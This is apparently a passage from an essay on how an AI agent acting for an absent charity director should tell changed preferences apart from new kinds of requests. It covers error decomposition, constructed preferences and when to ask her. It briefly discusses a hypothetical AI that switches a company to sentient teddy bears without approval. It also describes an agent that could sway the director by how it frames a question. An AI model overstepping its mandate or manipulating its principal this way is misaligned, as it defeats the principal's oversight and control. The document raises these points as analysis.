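Neither repeated questions nor the event trigger can detect a change while the director is out of reach, because the agent receives no answers that could surprise it. An event-triggered agent would be as sure about freezers in week 12 as on the day she left. This would be a serious mistake, because her silence isn't evidence that she still agrees with her old answers.

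The agent has to use rates it learned before she left. If 17% of her answers to repeated questions reversed within twelve weeks, and if reversals happen at a steady rate and are permanent, the risk that an answer has reversed grows by about 1.5 percentage points a week and reaches 9% by week 6. This rule is also based on elapsed time, but its rate comes from unchanged questions, so new lawsuits can't inflate it.

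Knowing about recent events can give the agent a better estimate than the average. Suppose that half of past twelve-week periods included an event that might have affected her views, such as a critical audit or a bereavement. In those periods 31% of her answers reversed, compared with 3% in the others, which gives the same average of 17%. The agent should use 31% if a colleague mentions that she has had a bereavement, and 3% if it knows that no such event has happened. If it hears nothing, but would normally hear of four events in five, the chance that there has been one falls from 50% to 17%, and the expected share of reversed answers falls to about 8%.

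These numbers are invented, and a record of 200 decisions would rarely include enough questions asked both before and after such events to estimate the real values well. The agent also may not be able to tell from a report of an event which way her preferences have changed. In the review by Murali and colleagues, one study found that patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home, while another found that patients in poorer health were more likely to switch to wanting to die in an institution. Unless the agent knows how this director responds to such an event, it should become less sure of its best guess but not replace it with the opposite one.

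## Dividing past errors between the two causes, and when this fails

When the director returns after twelve weeks, she can say how she would decide each request that arrived in her absence. She should do this before she sees the agent's decisions, which might sway her. The agent can then compare its errors on these requests with its errors on the record, and try to work out how much of the increase comes from the new mix of requests and how much from changes in her preferences.

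Suppose the agent followed the same rule throughout. Judged by her old answers, it got 5% of familiar requests and 40% of novel ones wrong. Judged by her new answers, it got 15% and 45% wrong. Over the same period the mix moved from 90% familiar and 10% novel to 40% familiar and 60% novel. The total error was 8.5% before she left, and is now

0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 45% = 33%.

Both causes contributed to this rise of 24.5 percentage points.

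### Comparing the two periods on a shared mix

Cai and colleagues divide such a rise with the help of a third mix, S, which contains only situations that occur in both periods. They move from the old mix to S while still judging by the old answers, then replace the old answers with the new ones while the mix stays at S, and finally move from S to the new mix. Let R_old(x) be the agent's error rate on request x by the director's old answers and R_new(x) its error rate by her new ones, and let E with a subscript stand for the average over that mix. Then

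rise in error =
[E_S(R_old) − E_old(R_old)] (mix, old to S)
\+ E_S(R_new − R_old) (change)
\+ [E_new(R_new) − E_S(R_new)] (mix, S to new).

If S is half familiar and half novel, the old error on S is 22.5% and the new error on S is 30%. The terms are therefore 14.0 points for the mix, 7.5 for change and 3.0 for the mix again. Other choices of S give other divisions of the same 24.5 points:

| S (familiar/novel) | Mix, old to S | Change | Mix, S to new |
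|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10, the old mix | 0 | 9.5 | 15.0 |
| 76/24 | 4.8 | 8.8 | 10.9 |
| 50/50 | 14.0 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| 40/60, the new mix | 17.5 | 7.0 | 0 |

The 76/24 mix comes from Cai and colleagues' recommended formula, which makes S proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), where p and q are the old and new mixes. This gives more weight to situations common in both periods. They also warn that the split between the two mix terms can be somewhat arbitrary, so it is often best to add them.

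The researchers tried the method on census data, using a model that predicted whether people had jobs. In one test they trained the model on data with too many people aged 25 or under, then applied it to the general population. The error rose by about 7.5 points, of which the method attributed 7.2 to the mix of people and 0.3 to change. It was right to attribute nearly all of the rise to the mix, since the researchers had altered only that. This diagnosis suggested reweighting the old data to resemble the general population, which raised accuracy from 69% to 80% without any new data from older people.

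### Why the share blamed on change depends on S

The agent's error would have risen by 17.5 points if only the mix of requests had changed, and by 9.5 if only the director's answers had changed. These add up to 27, but the actual rise was 24.5. The difference of −2.5 is an interaction between the two causes. The changes in her answers added ten points to the error on familiar requests but only five on novel ones, so they raised the overall error less once novel requests became common. The interaction is counted in the mix terms if S is the old mix, and in the change term if S is the new mix.

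The choice of mix can even reverse the sign of the change term. Suppose her new answers had happened to agree with the agent more often on novel requests, so that the error there fell from 40% to 30%. The change term would be +8 points on the old mix and −2 on the new one. All these figures are correct. Those based on the old mix show how much her changes would have altered the error rate if the post had stayed the same, and those based on the new mix show how much they altered it on the requests that came.

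S also affects how precisely the agent can estimate the change term. Suppose each period supplied 200 decisions. Only 20 of the old decisions concerned novel requests, so the five-point rise on those requests has a standard error of about 12 points, compared with about 4 for the ten-point rise on familiar requests. With S equal to the new mix, the change term is 7.0 with a standard error of 7.3, which is too imprecise to show that she changed. With the 76/24 mix, the change term is 8.8 and its standard error is 4.3.

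A single average is a poor summary in any case. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, give the example of a model that predicts hospital readmissions with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. The small difference could hide serious harm to one group of patients. Their method uses the new mix as S and tests whether either cause has raised the error by more than a chosen tolerance in any group above a chosen size. This yes-or-no test needs less data than an estimate for every group. The charity's agent has only two groups, so it can report the rises of ten and five points, which don't depend on S.

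Even these figures count errors, not reversed answers, so they don't measure how much the director has changed. If reversals were equally likely where the agent had been right and where it had been wrong, the share of answers that reversed could be calculated from the formula for repeated questions, with the old error rate in place of n and the new one in place of D. A rise from 5% to 15% on familiar requests then implies that 11% of her answers reversed, and a rise from 40% to 45% on novel requests implies that 25% did. Her views may therefore have changed more on novel requests, even though the agent's error rate rose less there, since many of those reversals turned its mistakes into correct decisions. The change term would also rise if her answers became noisier while her preferences stayed the same.

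### Sharing out the interaction

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, avoid choosing S by averaging over the orders in which the causes could have acted. This average is the Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a joint gain among the players who produced it. If the director's answers change before the mix moves, change accounts for 9.5 points and the mix for 15.0. If the mix moves first, change accounts for 7.0 and the mix for 17.5. The averages are 8.25 for change and 16.25 for the mix, which assigns half of the interaction to each cause.

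Dividing the interaction equally has the advantage that swapping the two periods only reverses the signs. If S were instead fixed at the old mix, someone who started from the new period would get 7.0 points for change rather than 9.5. But the equal split is a convention, and nothing about the director makes 8.25 more accurate than 7.0 or 9.5.

Averaging over orders is more useful when there are many causes. In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues removed many older patients from the data of hospitals in the American Midwest, trained a model on that data to predict deaths in intensive care, and then applied it to hospitals in the South. The method attributed 29.5% of the resulting rise in error to age. When they added older patients to the training data, the rise shrank by 36.6%.

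The method requires a diagram of which variables influence which, because the same rise in error can have different causes depending on the direction of influence. For a principal, the direction is usually clear, since the request comes before the answer. The method also requires data on every variable in the diagram, and every situation in the new period must have been possible in the old one.

### Finding what the principal changed her mind about

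A total for change doesn't identify which of her views changed. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, look for the few features whose effect on the answer is different. They keep the old model and fit a correction to the new answers:

new prediction = old prediction + δ₁x₁ + … + δₖxₖ.

The fit includes a penalty on the size of the δs, which sets most of them to zero. If the charity's only nonzero δ were a negative one on "involves travel", the agent would conclude that the director had become stricter about travel and that its other old answers still held.

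In simulations based on hospital costs, a version that compares each feature with a synthetic decoy found over half of the changed features from 100 answers in the new period, and over 85% from 500. Lyu and colleagues also examined 87 cases in which a model that predicts income did worse in a different American state. In every case, a correction using fewer than half of the features recovered 90% of the lost performance, and in many cases fewer than 5% were enough. If people's preferences also change in only a few respects at a time, the agent can keep most of its record. But the income cases involved differences between populations. Also, a charity that receives 50 requests in twelve weeks has too few new answers for much confidence in the result.

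### When a situation occurs in only one period

Now suppose that 10% of the new requests are for lawsuits, that the record contains no such requests, and that the agent decided 45% of them wrongly. The director may have held her present views on lawsuits all along, in which case the agent guessed badly. Or she may have agreed with all of the agent's guesses on the day she left and changed her mind since. Both histories produce the same record and the same review. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows more generally that where the situations in the two periods don't overlap, the measured change in answers can take arbitrary values. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) likewise concludes that nobody can rigorously estimate that change.

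Because an error rate must lie between 0% and 100%, the agent can at least calculate a range. Let the rest of the new mix be 40% familiar requests and 50% novel ones that have precedents. Their contribution to the change term, with S equal to the new mix, is

0.4 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5 points.

Lawsuits add 4.5 points if the agent would have got every one right by her old views, and subtract 5.5 if it would have got every one wrong, so the change term lies between 1 and 11 points. The width of this range, in percentage points, always equals the percentage of new requests without precedent. The division is therefore still useful when only a few requests lack precedent, but worthless when most do.

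Cai and colleagues exclude such requests from S, so any error on them goes into the mix term from S to the new period, even if a change of mind caused it. In another of their census tests, the training data contained nobody over 25, and the method assigned 17.2 points of the rise in error to this term. That was correct because the researchers had created the gap themselves. But if older people's chances of having a job had also changed between the two sets of data, the method would have assigned that effect to the same term.

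Asking her more questions after her return can't reveal her earlier view, because her answers show only her present one. Minutes or emails from before she left might reveal it, but searching for them takes effort and may turn up nothing. She could also have decided a few imagined lawsuits before leaving, but this would have taken up her time, and people don't always decide real cases the way they said they would decide imagined ones.

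The agent can use an assumption in place of the missing answers. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) examines the same problem in studies that compare treated and untreated people. Researchers can manage with less overlap between the two groups, the paper notes, if they are willing to assume something about how outcomes depend on people's characteristics. The agent might assume that its error on lawsuits rose by five points, as it did on other novel requests, which would make the change term exactly 7.0. But neither period contains any evidence on whether this assumption holds for lawsuits.

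### When the record omits a circumstance

Overlap is not enough if the descriptions leave out something that affects the director's answers. Suppose she approves 90% of travel grants when the travel budget is healthy and 10% when it is tight, and has always done so. The budget was tight for 20% of the travel requests in the record. While she was away, the trustees cut it, and it was tight for 90% of the new ones. Her approval rate for travel falls from

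0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%

to

0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 10% = 18%.

If the agent recorded the applicant, the purpose and the amount but not the budget, she seems to have become less willing to approve travel. If the agent approved every travel request, its error rate would have risen from 26% to 82%, and the three-term sum would attribute all 56 points to changed preferences. If it also recorded the budget, its error rate would be 10% with a healthy budget and 90% with a tight one in both periods, and the sum would attribute all 56 points to the different mix of healthy and tight budgets.

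Once the budget recovers, an agent that mistakenly believes she has lost interest in travel will keep refusing grants that she would approve nine times out of ten.

Cai and colleagues reproduced the problem with their employment model. They trained it on people in West Virginia, without data on education, and applied it to Maryland, where its accuracy was 61% instead of 70%. The method attributed 6.3 points of the rise in error to change, and only 0.8 and 1.4 to the two mix terms. But people in Maryland tend to have more education, which affects their chances of having a job. An analyst without data on education could mistake this for a difference in how employment depends on people's characteristics. When the researchers added education and retrained the model on West Virginia, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

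A program can also cause the problem by discarding information. Cai and colleagues compared two programs that classify land use from satellite images, training them on images from before 2013 and testing them on images from 2016 or later. For the program trained in the ordinary way, the mix terms accounted for the entire 7.4-point rise in error. The other program had learned to describe images in a way that made old and new ones hard to tell apart. Its mix terms came to only 1.7 points, but its change term was 5.3, and it classified the new images no better. Both programs had the same images and correct labels, so the diagnoses differed because the programs described the images differently.

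One omitted circumstance can affect both the mix of requests and the answers to them. *When Shift Happens* (2025) shows that when an unobserved variable influences both inputs and outcomes, a shift in that variable can cause covariate shift and change P(y|x) at the same time. A recession could do this to the charity by bringing more requests from food banks while reducing donations.

It is therefore risky to count whatever the mix fails to explain as preference change. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) proposes a procedure of this kind for credit-scoring models. It tests whether changes in the borrower population explain a decline in performance, and attributes any remaining gap to deterioration of the model itself. In the travel example, the budget cut would cause the remaining gap. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*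 (2020) states that such a gap can be read causally only if the analysis adjusts for the variables relevant to how the outcome arises, and that data often lack some of them.

### Priorities that move with the context

Some recent work treats shifting priorities as the normal case. *Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) models an agent with several objectives whose weights drift with unmodelled factors such as urgency or scarcity. In its example, a person in a queue for food waits patiently at first, but pushes in as hunger grows and time runs out. We could say that the person's preferences have changed, since fairness now counts for less, or that they always preferred to wait unless they were about to go hungry.

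The same choice arises with the director. Suppose she scores each grant by its benefit and its strain on the budget, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in good times and 0.3 and 0.7 in bad. A trip with a benefit of 6 and a strain of 4 scores

0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 4 = 3.0 in good times and 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 4 = −1.0 in bad.

She follows one fixed rule with two cases, depending on the state of the budget, so her preferences haven't changed. Her weights seem to drift only when the description of the trip is incomplete because it leaves out the state of the budget.

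Cao and colleagues' system fits that reading better than their language suggests. It infers the weights from a short history of recent states, which in the queue include the agent's energy and the time left before the deadline. After training, the weights are a fixed function of recorded circumstances. The system got food in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for an agent with fixed weights and 25% for the best other method. In a maze where deadlines, hazards and energy costs changed without warning, it succeeded in 59% of trials, while no other method exceeded about 1%. However, the researchers designed these tasks so that fixed weights would do badly, and the system learned its weights from its own rewards, not from a person's answers. The results support recording the context, but they don't show how often people's priorities change with it.

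### What it costs to rule out a hidden circumstance

The agent can simply assume that nothing relevant is missing from its descriptions. This costs nothing, but the record and the review can't test it. The agent can, however, calculate how important a missing circumstance would have to be. If the circumstance became more common, from a share a of requests to a share b, and the agent's error is e₁ when it is present and e₀ when it is absent, then it raises the error by

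(b − a)(e₁ − e₀).

For the travel grants this is 0.7 × 80 = 56 points, which accounts for the whole rise. To explain the ten-point rise on familiar requests, a circumstance that went from 20% to 60% of cases would need to add 25 points to the error wherever it was present. If nobody at the charity can think of a circumstance that has such a large effect and became that much more common, preference change is the more likely explanation.

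Asking the director for her reasons is often quicker. If she says "we can't afford it this year", the agent can add the budget to its descriptions. People's explanations of their own choices can be wrong, though, so it is safer for the agent to repeat an old travel request with its original budget attached. If she still approves it, the budget probably explains her refusals. This takes more of her time, and she has to set aside what she knows about the charity's present finances.

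The agent could also record more about each request from the start. D'Amour and colleagues point out that richer descriptions make hidden causes less likely but also make overlap harder to achieve. Suppose each of ten independent features occurs in 40% of old requests and 60% of new ones. Requests with any given feature are 1.5 times as common as before, but requests with all ten are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as common. If a classifier can identify the period of nearly every request from its description alone, the agent has few situations in which to compare the director's old and new answers.

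The travel budget can illustrate both failures. If it was tight for 8 of the 40 travel requests in the record, adding it to the descriptions solves the problem, because the agent can compare the new refusals with those eight decisions. If the budget had never been tight before, adding it leaves the new requests without precedent. The agent then avoids falsely concluding that the director has turned against travel, but it can't tell whether she would always have refused such trips on a tight budget. To find out, it would need evidence from before she left of how she handled travel requests when money was short.

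## When the principal has no settled view of the new situation

Under covariate shift, the answer to each request stays the same, which assumes that even a request nobody has made before already has an answer. If the tenants' lawsuit has one, f(x) has a value there that the agent doesn't know because it isn't in the record. But the director may never have considered whether a charity should pay for litigation, and her other opinions may not settle the question. In that case, f has no value for the lawsuit, so the agent has nothing to estimate.

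A request can be unlike anything in the record without raising this problem. If someone asked for £1,500 to bribe a councillor, the director would refuse at once, as she would have three years ago. The lawsuit is different because she has reasons on both sides and has never had to weigh them.

### Situations outside anyone's experience

Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, raises the objection in a post on the AI Alignment Forum. A machine-learning model has a training distribution, the range of cases it learned from. Armstrong argues that people have one too, made up of the real and imagined situations about which they have firm or vague preferences. Outside that range, they don't yet have a preference and have to work one out.

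In his example, an AI runs a company and has learned from past decisions by chief executives to maximise the value of the shares. It switches the company to making teddy bears that are partly sentient and partly grown from cloned human brain tissue. The teddies work as personal assistants, and the shareholders receive prototypes at their annual meeting. The AI has planned everything that happens next. The public is appalled, the government bans further production, and the company closes. The shares are now worthless, but the shareholders own the only such teddies in existence, which brings them prestige. The teddies are also good listeners and excellent at managing their owners' online accounts.

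It is hard to say whether the AI did what the shareholders wanted. Part of the difficulty is familiar, since they lost money and gained something else, and one can try to compare the two. But whether anyone should make such teddies is a new moral question for most people. Armstrong expects them to approach it through analogies, such as the use of human tissue, the keeping of pets, or the relation of master to servant. These analogies support different verdicts, and he thinks a person's verdict may depend on which analogy comes to mind first and how the person heard about the case. He says he could reach either verdict himself. If so, even a perfect survey of the shareholders' preferences on the day before the meeting would not have contained the answer.

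Armstrong calls our values in such cases underdefined but not undefined, and he doesn't conclude that every answer is equally good. He notes that people rarely decide that the right course would have been to hack the share price display. A thought experiment about sentient teddies can't show how often an ordinary grant request is underdefined in this way.

### Concepts that come apart

Armstrong traces the problem to what he calls model splintering. Most human concepts bundle features that usually occur together, and a concept splinters when a change in the world separates them. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short introduction that Armstrong co-wrote, uses the example of death. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the stopping of the heart, because a stopped heart came with permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Then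 surgeons learned to transplant hearts, and a patient whose heart had stopped could soon be walking again. A police AI with the old definition would arrest the surgeons for killing their patients.

The director's idea of a good cause could splinter in the same way. Suppose every equipment grant in the record helped people in hardship and also kept the charity out of local disputes. Let a be the weight she gives to relieving hardship and b the weight she gives to staying out of disputes. A freezer for the food bank then scores a + b. The tenants' lawsuit relieves hardship but takes a side, so it scores a − b. If her scores for freezers average 1.5, all of these weights fit the record equally well:

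| Weight on hardship (a) | Weight on neutrality (b) | Freezer (a + b) | Lawsuit (a − b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 | −1.0 |

The agent could estimate a + b more precisely from another thousand freezer decisions, but it would learn nothing about a − b. If the director had settled weights for the two aims, the agent could learn them by asking her about the lawsuit. But she has never had to trade one aim against the other, so a and b may not have separate values until she does.

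### Preferences that people form when asked

Psychologists have found similar gaps in much more ordinary decisions. In experiments later included in their collection *The Construction of Preference* (2006), Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic compared two ways of asking people about gambles. One gamble offered a high chance of a small prize, and the other a low chance of a large prize. Suppose the first is a 90% chance of £10 and the second a 20% chance of £45, so that each is worth £9 on average. When people chose which gamble to play, they tended to pick the likely small prize. When they put a price on each gamble, many of the same people set a higher price on the unlikely large one. Someone with a fixed preference should rank the gambles the same way by either method. Lichtenstein and Slovic also found such reversals when they repeated the experiment in Las Vegas.

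Answer noise can't easily explain this result, because it would not by itself make the reversals run mostly in one direction. The result also means that an agent could ask a question ten times in the same form, get the same answer each time, and never discover that another form would have produced the opposite ranking.

Slovic concluded in *The construction of preference* (1995) that people often construct their preferences as they answer questions about them. He asked in what sense preferences exist if equivalent questions produce different rankings of the options. *Constructive consumer choice processes* (Bettman, Luce and Payne, 1998) suggests that people often have no well-defined preference ready because they can process only so much information, so they build one with whatever strategy suits the task. Simon and colleagues (2008) add that people often change their preferences while making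 a decision.

The gambles involved nothing morally new, so people can construct preferences outside unprecedented situations too. This doesn't mean that every preference is constructed. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research that found that after people choose between options, they often value the chosen one more and the rejected one less. This happens mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. The director's three years of freezer decisions therefore probably reflect a view she already holds, whereas her first decision on a lawsuit could help to create one.

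Some of the errors relatives make when predicting a patient's choices may have the same cause. A patient who has never thought about life support may form a view during the interview, in which case the relative had no existing view to predict.

### Defining the preference by a question

One reply to the objection is to define the director's preference as what she would say if asked under stated conditions. For example, she might read the request in writing, see the arguments for and against, know the state of the reserves, and have a day to think. Her preference about the lawsuit is then the answer she would give under those conditions, even if nobody ever asks her. f(x) then has a value for every request someone could put to her, so covariate shift makes sense again.

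Carroll and colleagues use a similar working definition for AI systems. They define a person's reward function as what the best available technique for learning people's preferences would output if it were used to learn how she, in her present state of mind, would evaluate any possible event. They don't claim that this would reveal her true preferences, and they doubt that a single true reward function exists.

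The definition depends on the technique as well as the person. If a better technique came into use while the director was away, her reward function could change even though she had not. To measure a change in her preferences, the agent must therefore use the same technique at both dates.

The harder problem is choosing the conditions. Some philosophers and AI researchers have proposed ideal ones, in which a person's real preferences are those she would have if she knew more and thought faster, or if she were an impartial observer with complete information. Carroll and colleagues object that nobody can put a person in such a state, so the agent has to choose among ordinary conditions, and the choice can affect the answer. In a classic experiment that Kanwal and Tran describe, people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard how many patients survive it than when they heard how many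 die, although the probabilities were identical. The order of questions also affects answers in surveys. Carlson and Bond (2006) warn that seemingly trivial differences in context can dramatically alter the preferences people report.

An agent could truthfully tell the director either that the tenants want to keep their homes or that they want the charity's money for a court case against a local landlord. If she would approve the request after hearing the first description and refuse it after hearing the second, or the reverse, she has two preferences under the definition, and the agent must decide which description to rely on.

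Careful questioning can reduce the problem. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, compare measuring preferences to architecture rather than archaeology, because the questioner helps build the preferences being measured. They propose a "building code" for doing this well and say it should depend on the purpose of the question. An agent trying to predict how the director will react to a letter between meetings should let her answer quickly, whereas one seeking a lasting policy on lawsuits should give her time. According to *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice*, context also affects people less when they state a price than when they choose between options. The agent might therefore ask how much she would give the tenants, but an answer that varies less with context isn't necessarily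 closer to what she cares about.

### Extrapolating from broader values

Another reply is that the director has views that bear on the lawsuit, even if she has none about lawsuits themselves. She cares about families in hardship, the charity's good name and the wishes of its donors, and the agent can reason from these. Kanwal and Tran describe preferences as layered, ranging from momentary wants and practical goals to long-term commitments and abstract values. The abstract values are relatively persistent, so they may still hold when she has no view on the specific question.

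Franklin and colleagues call this value extrapolation, which aims to extend a concept to new circumstances while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. For death, the result was a definition based on the brain, which may need another revision if doctors learn to repair brains. This example suits the reply well because nearly everyone would agree that the police AI was wrong to arrest the surgeons, including people who had always defined death by the heart. They cared about the permanent loss of a person, and that concern, rather than their definition, settled the case.

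The teddies are a harder case, because the relevant values conflict and none clearly takes priority. A real example of such a conflict arose when southern American states began to secede in 1860. President James Buchanan held that secession was illegal but that the federal government had no power to prevent it. His successor, Abraham Lincoln, applied the same constitution differently and used war powers to stop it. Neither position was absurd, and the constitution's text did not settle which was right.

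Broad values can therefore rule out some answers without selecting one. Kanwal and Tran note that values guide behaviour without uniquely determining it. Franklin and colleagues hope that extrapolation can recover a "true underlying reward function" from limited data, but this assumes that one exists. In the lawsuit example, the agent can be confident that the director wouldn't pay for a malicious claim. If the claim is fair, the agent still has to weigh hardship against neutrality, and the director's values may not determine how much each should count.

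### What the agent should conclude

When the director has a settled view that the agent doesn't know, old minutes or emails may reveal it. If she has no view, searching more old records cannremove the doubt, because none of them could contain her answer. Even a perfect model of her mind on the day she left might predict that she would approve the tenants' request under one description and refuse it under another. Only she can settle the matter, so the agent should describe its doubt as a question she hasn't decided, not as a fact it failed to look up.

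The lack of a settled view also limits how accurate any agent could be. Suppose an agent decides 100 novel requests and the director later disagrees with 40 of the decisions. If she had no settled view on 30 of the requests, and nobody could have predicted her eventual answers to those better than chance, about 15 of the disagreements were unavoidable. Better information could have prevented at most the other 25.

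If her answer differs from the agent's prediction, that is not evidence that her preferences have changed, because she may have formed her view only while reading the letter. When the agent divides its errors after her return, the range of 1 to 11 percentage points for change also depends on her having had an earlier answer to each lawsuit. If she had none, the change term is undefined for lawsuits, and the agent should calculate it only over the overlap.

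Her first answer gives the agent a baseline. If she approves the lawsuit in week 12 and refuses an identical one six months later, she may have changed her mind. The agent should store the wording and order of its questions with her answer, because otherwise it could mistake the effect of different wording or order for a change in her preferences. It also shouldn't assume that her answers on lawsuits are as noisy as those on freezers. A view she formed last month may be easier to change than one she has acted on for three years, or she may defend it more firmly because she remembers choosing it.

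When the director telephones, the agent has a chance to influence her, especially on questions she has not yet settled. An agent that had already promised the tenants their money could get her approval by mentioning their children first and the court case last. To guard against this, the director and the agent can agree on the form of such questions before she leaves, and the agent can present the considerations on both sides each time. The form will still affect her answers, but the agent can't choose it to get the answer it wants.

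## Whether to act, ask or wait

Suppose that on her next absence the director leaves the number of a village shop, two hours' walk from where she is staying. The agent can now reach her, but each question takes up half her day. Put the cost of a question at 15 and the cost of a wrong decision at 100, in any unit that makes the two comparable. If her answer settles the matter, the agent should ask whenever

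chance of error × 100 > 15,

that is, whenever the chance of error is above 15%.

### Weighing an error against a question

The table applies this rule to the food bank's freezer and the tenants' lawsuit for the director who never changes. One column uses the estimate that rises with elapsed time, and the other uses the agent's actual error rates of 5% on familiar requests and 40% on novel ones.

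| Request | Time-only estimate | Separate estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Freezer, week 12 | 26 against 15: ask | 5 against 15: act |
| Lawsuit, week 1 | 8.5 against 15: act | 40 against 15: ask |

Using separate estimates reverses both decisions. The time-only agent loses 15 by asking about the freezer and an expected 40 by not asking about the lawsuit, for a total of 55. The agent with separate estimates loses an expected 5 by not asking about the freezer and 15 by asking about the lawsuit, for a total of 20.

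Over the whole twelve weeks of that example, with 200 requests a week, the totals are:

| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Always act | 41,400 |
| Always ask | 36,000 |
| Ask by the time-only estimate | 32,700 |
| Ask by separate estimates | 20,400 |

Compared with asking about everything, separate estimates save 43%, while the time-only rule saves only 9% because the agent asks nothing for five weeks and then asks about every request, including those involving freezers.

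If the director does change, the agent's estimate for freezers should account for elapsed time. By the earlier figure, 17% of her answers reverse within twelve weeks, building up steadily. If a share c of her answers has reversed, the agent's error on familiar requests rises from 5% to 5% + 0.9c, which passes 15% in week 8. From then on the agent should ask about freezers too, unless it has news of her. If it knows that nothing has happened to unsettle her views, c is 3% and the error is about 8%, so it can keep acting without asking. If it hears of a bereavement, c is 31% and the error is about 33%, so it should ask at once, whatever the week.

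The 15% threshold also depends on the stakes. An error over a £20,000 minibus might mean a loss of 400, so even a 5% chance of one justifies a question. An error over a £40 grant might mean a loss of only 20, and then even a 40% chance doesn't. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this on language models that could question a user before acting. One test mixed two guessing games. Naming the right animal out of 100 earned 1 point, and naming the right disease out of 15, based on real conversations between doctors and patients, earned 10. One agent asked questions until its confidence passed a fixed level, which was the same for both games. With a small penalty for each question, it scored 11.49 at its best level, 90%, while an agent that weighed what each question might gain scored 14.14. Across all tasks and penalties, the weighing agent matched or beat the best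 hand-tuned rival in 18 of 20 cases. But it took its probabilities from the language model's own estimates, and the rule can't correct a bad probability, so an agent given the time-only figures would still telephone about the freezer.

### What an answer is worth

Dong and colleagues use a more general rule, which the agent needs when an answer might not settle the matter. The value of a question is

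expected result of the best action after the answer − expected result of the best action now,

and the agent asks if this exceeds the cost. An answer that could not change the agent's decision is therefore worth nothing.

Suppose a trustee offers to say what the director would want, and is right 80% of the time on any request. For the lawsuit, the agent's best guess is that she would refuse, with a 40% chance of being wrong. Following the trustee would cut that chance by 20 percentage points, to 20%. If he predicted her only as well as relatives predict patients, at 68%, following him would cut it by 8 points. His advice wouldn't help with the freezer, because the director would approve with a probability of 95%, and that would fall only to 83% if the trustee said no, so the agent would approve anyway.

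The agent might also find the answer by searching old minutes and emails. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model an agent that can search, ask, or get on with the parts of its task that don't depend on the answer. Let p be the chance that the records contain the answer, and α the chance that one search finds it if they do. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

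pα(1 − α)^k / [1 − p + p(1 − α)^k].

With p and α both at one half, the chance of success is 25% for the first search, 17% for the second and 10% for the third. If a search costs 2 and a successful one avoids a question that costs 15, the first search is worth 3.75, the second 2.5 and the third 1.5. The agent should therefore search up to twice and telephone if both searches fail. If the director has never formed a view on lawsuits, p is zero and the agent should not search.

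Wang and colleagues assume that whatever a search finds is correct. This assumption is reasonable for a missing fact, and often for a new kind of request, where an old email may show what the director thought. It fails when the agent suspects that her preferences have changed, because the email, like the rest of the record, would predate the change.

Waiting adds to the cost of asking. In their model the person is available in each period only with some probability a, so an answer takes 1/a periods on average. If the shop can find the director one week in four, the agent waits about four weeks. With a delay cost of w per week, asking about the lawsuit costs 15 + 4w, which is less than an expected loss of 40 only if w is below 6.25. Less time is lost if the agent asks early and works through the freezers while it waits. Wang and colleagues show that an agent with other work to do can benefit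 from asking sooner, so it can't decide when to ask from its own uncertainty alone.

They also show that when several agents share one person, no ranking that scores each agent's question separately gives the best order for answering them. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its loss was on average 0.07% above the minimum possible, and 18% to 31% below that of three common rules for when to ask. The charity has one agent, but its director also has trustees and staff who may want the same phone call.

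### A question for each kind of doubt

Once the agent has decided to ask, what it should ask depends on the source of its doubt. For a novel request, it should ask about the request itself, as in the earlier variance example.

The principal's answer about one novel request may also cover later ones. If an error on a new kind of small grant would lose 20 and the chance of error is 40%, the expected loss is 8, too little to justify a call. If the agent expects three such requests, the expected loss is 24 and it should ask now. Asking is most useful when the case resembles the others the agent expects, and when the agent also asks which details would have changed her answer.

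When the agent suspects a change, a question about the latest request tells it less than it could learn from an old question whose answer bears on many decisions. How often to repeat such a question depends on the measured rate of change. Suppose a view governs m decisions a week, and the chance that it reverses is r per week. A reversal makes those decisions wrong until the agent finds out. If the agent checks every T weeks, a reversal goes unnoticed for T/2 weeks on average, and the cost per week is about

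15/T + 100 × m × r × T/2.

The weekly cost is lowest when T = √(30/(100mr)). With two freezer decisions a week and r at 1.5%, the agent should check about every three weeks, which costs 9.5 a week. Checking weekly would cost 16.5 a week, and checking every twelve weeks would cost 19.25. If the measured rate were a quarter as high, the interval would double to about six weeks.

The formula assumes that one answer reveals the change, so the old question should be one on which she was nearly always clear. If a change of mind about freezers usually comes with one about laptops and vans, m should include all of those decisions, and the check is worth making more often.

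A principal with no settled view needs an explanation of the options as well as a question. Suppose the agent counts as correct the answer the director would give after hearing both sides, and a hasty answer has a 20% chance of differing from it. A quick call about the lawsuit then reduces the chance of error from 40% to 20%, which is a gain of 20, minus 15 for the time it takes, or 5 overall. A full explanation might take twice as long, but it removes the whole chance of error, which is a gain of 40, minus 30 for the time, or 10 overall.

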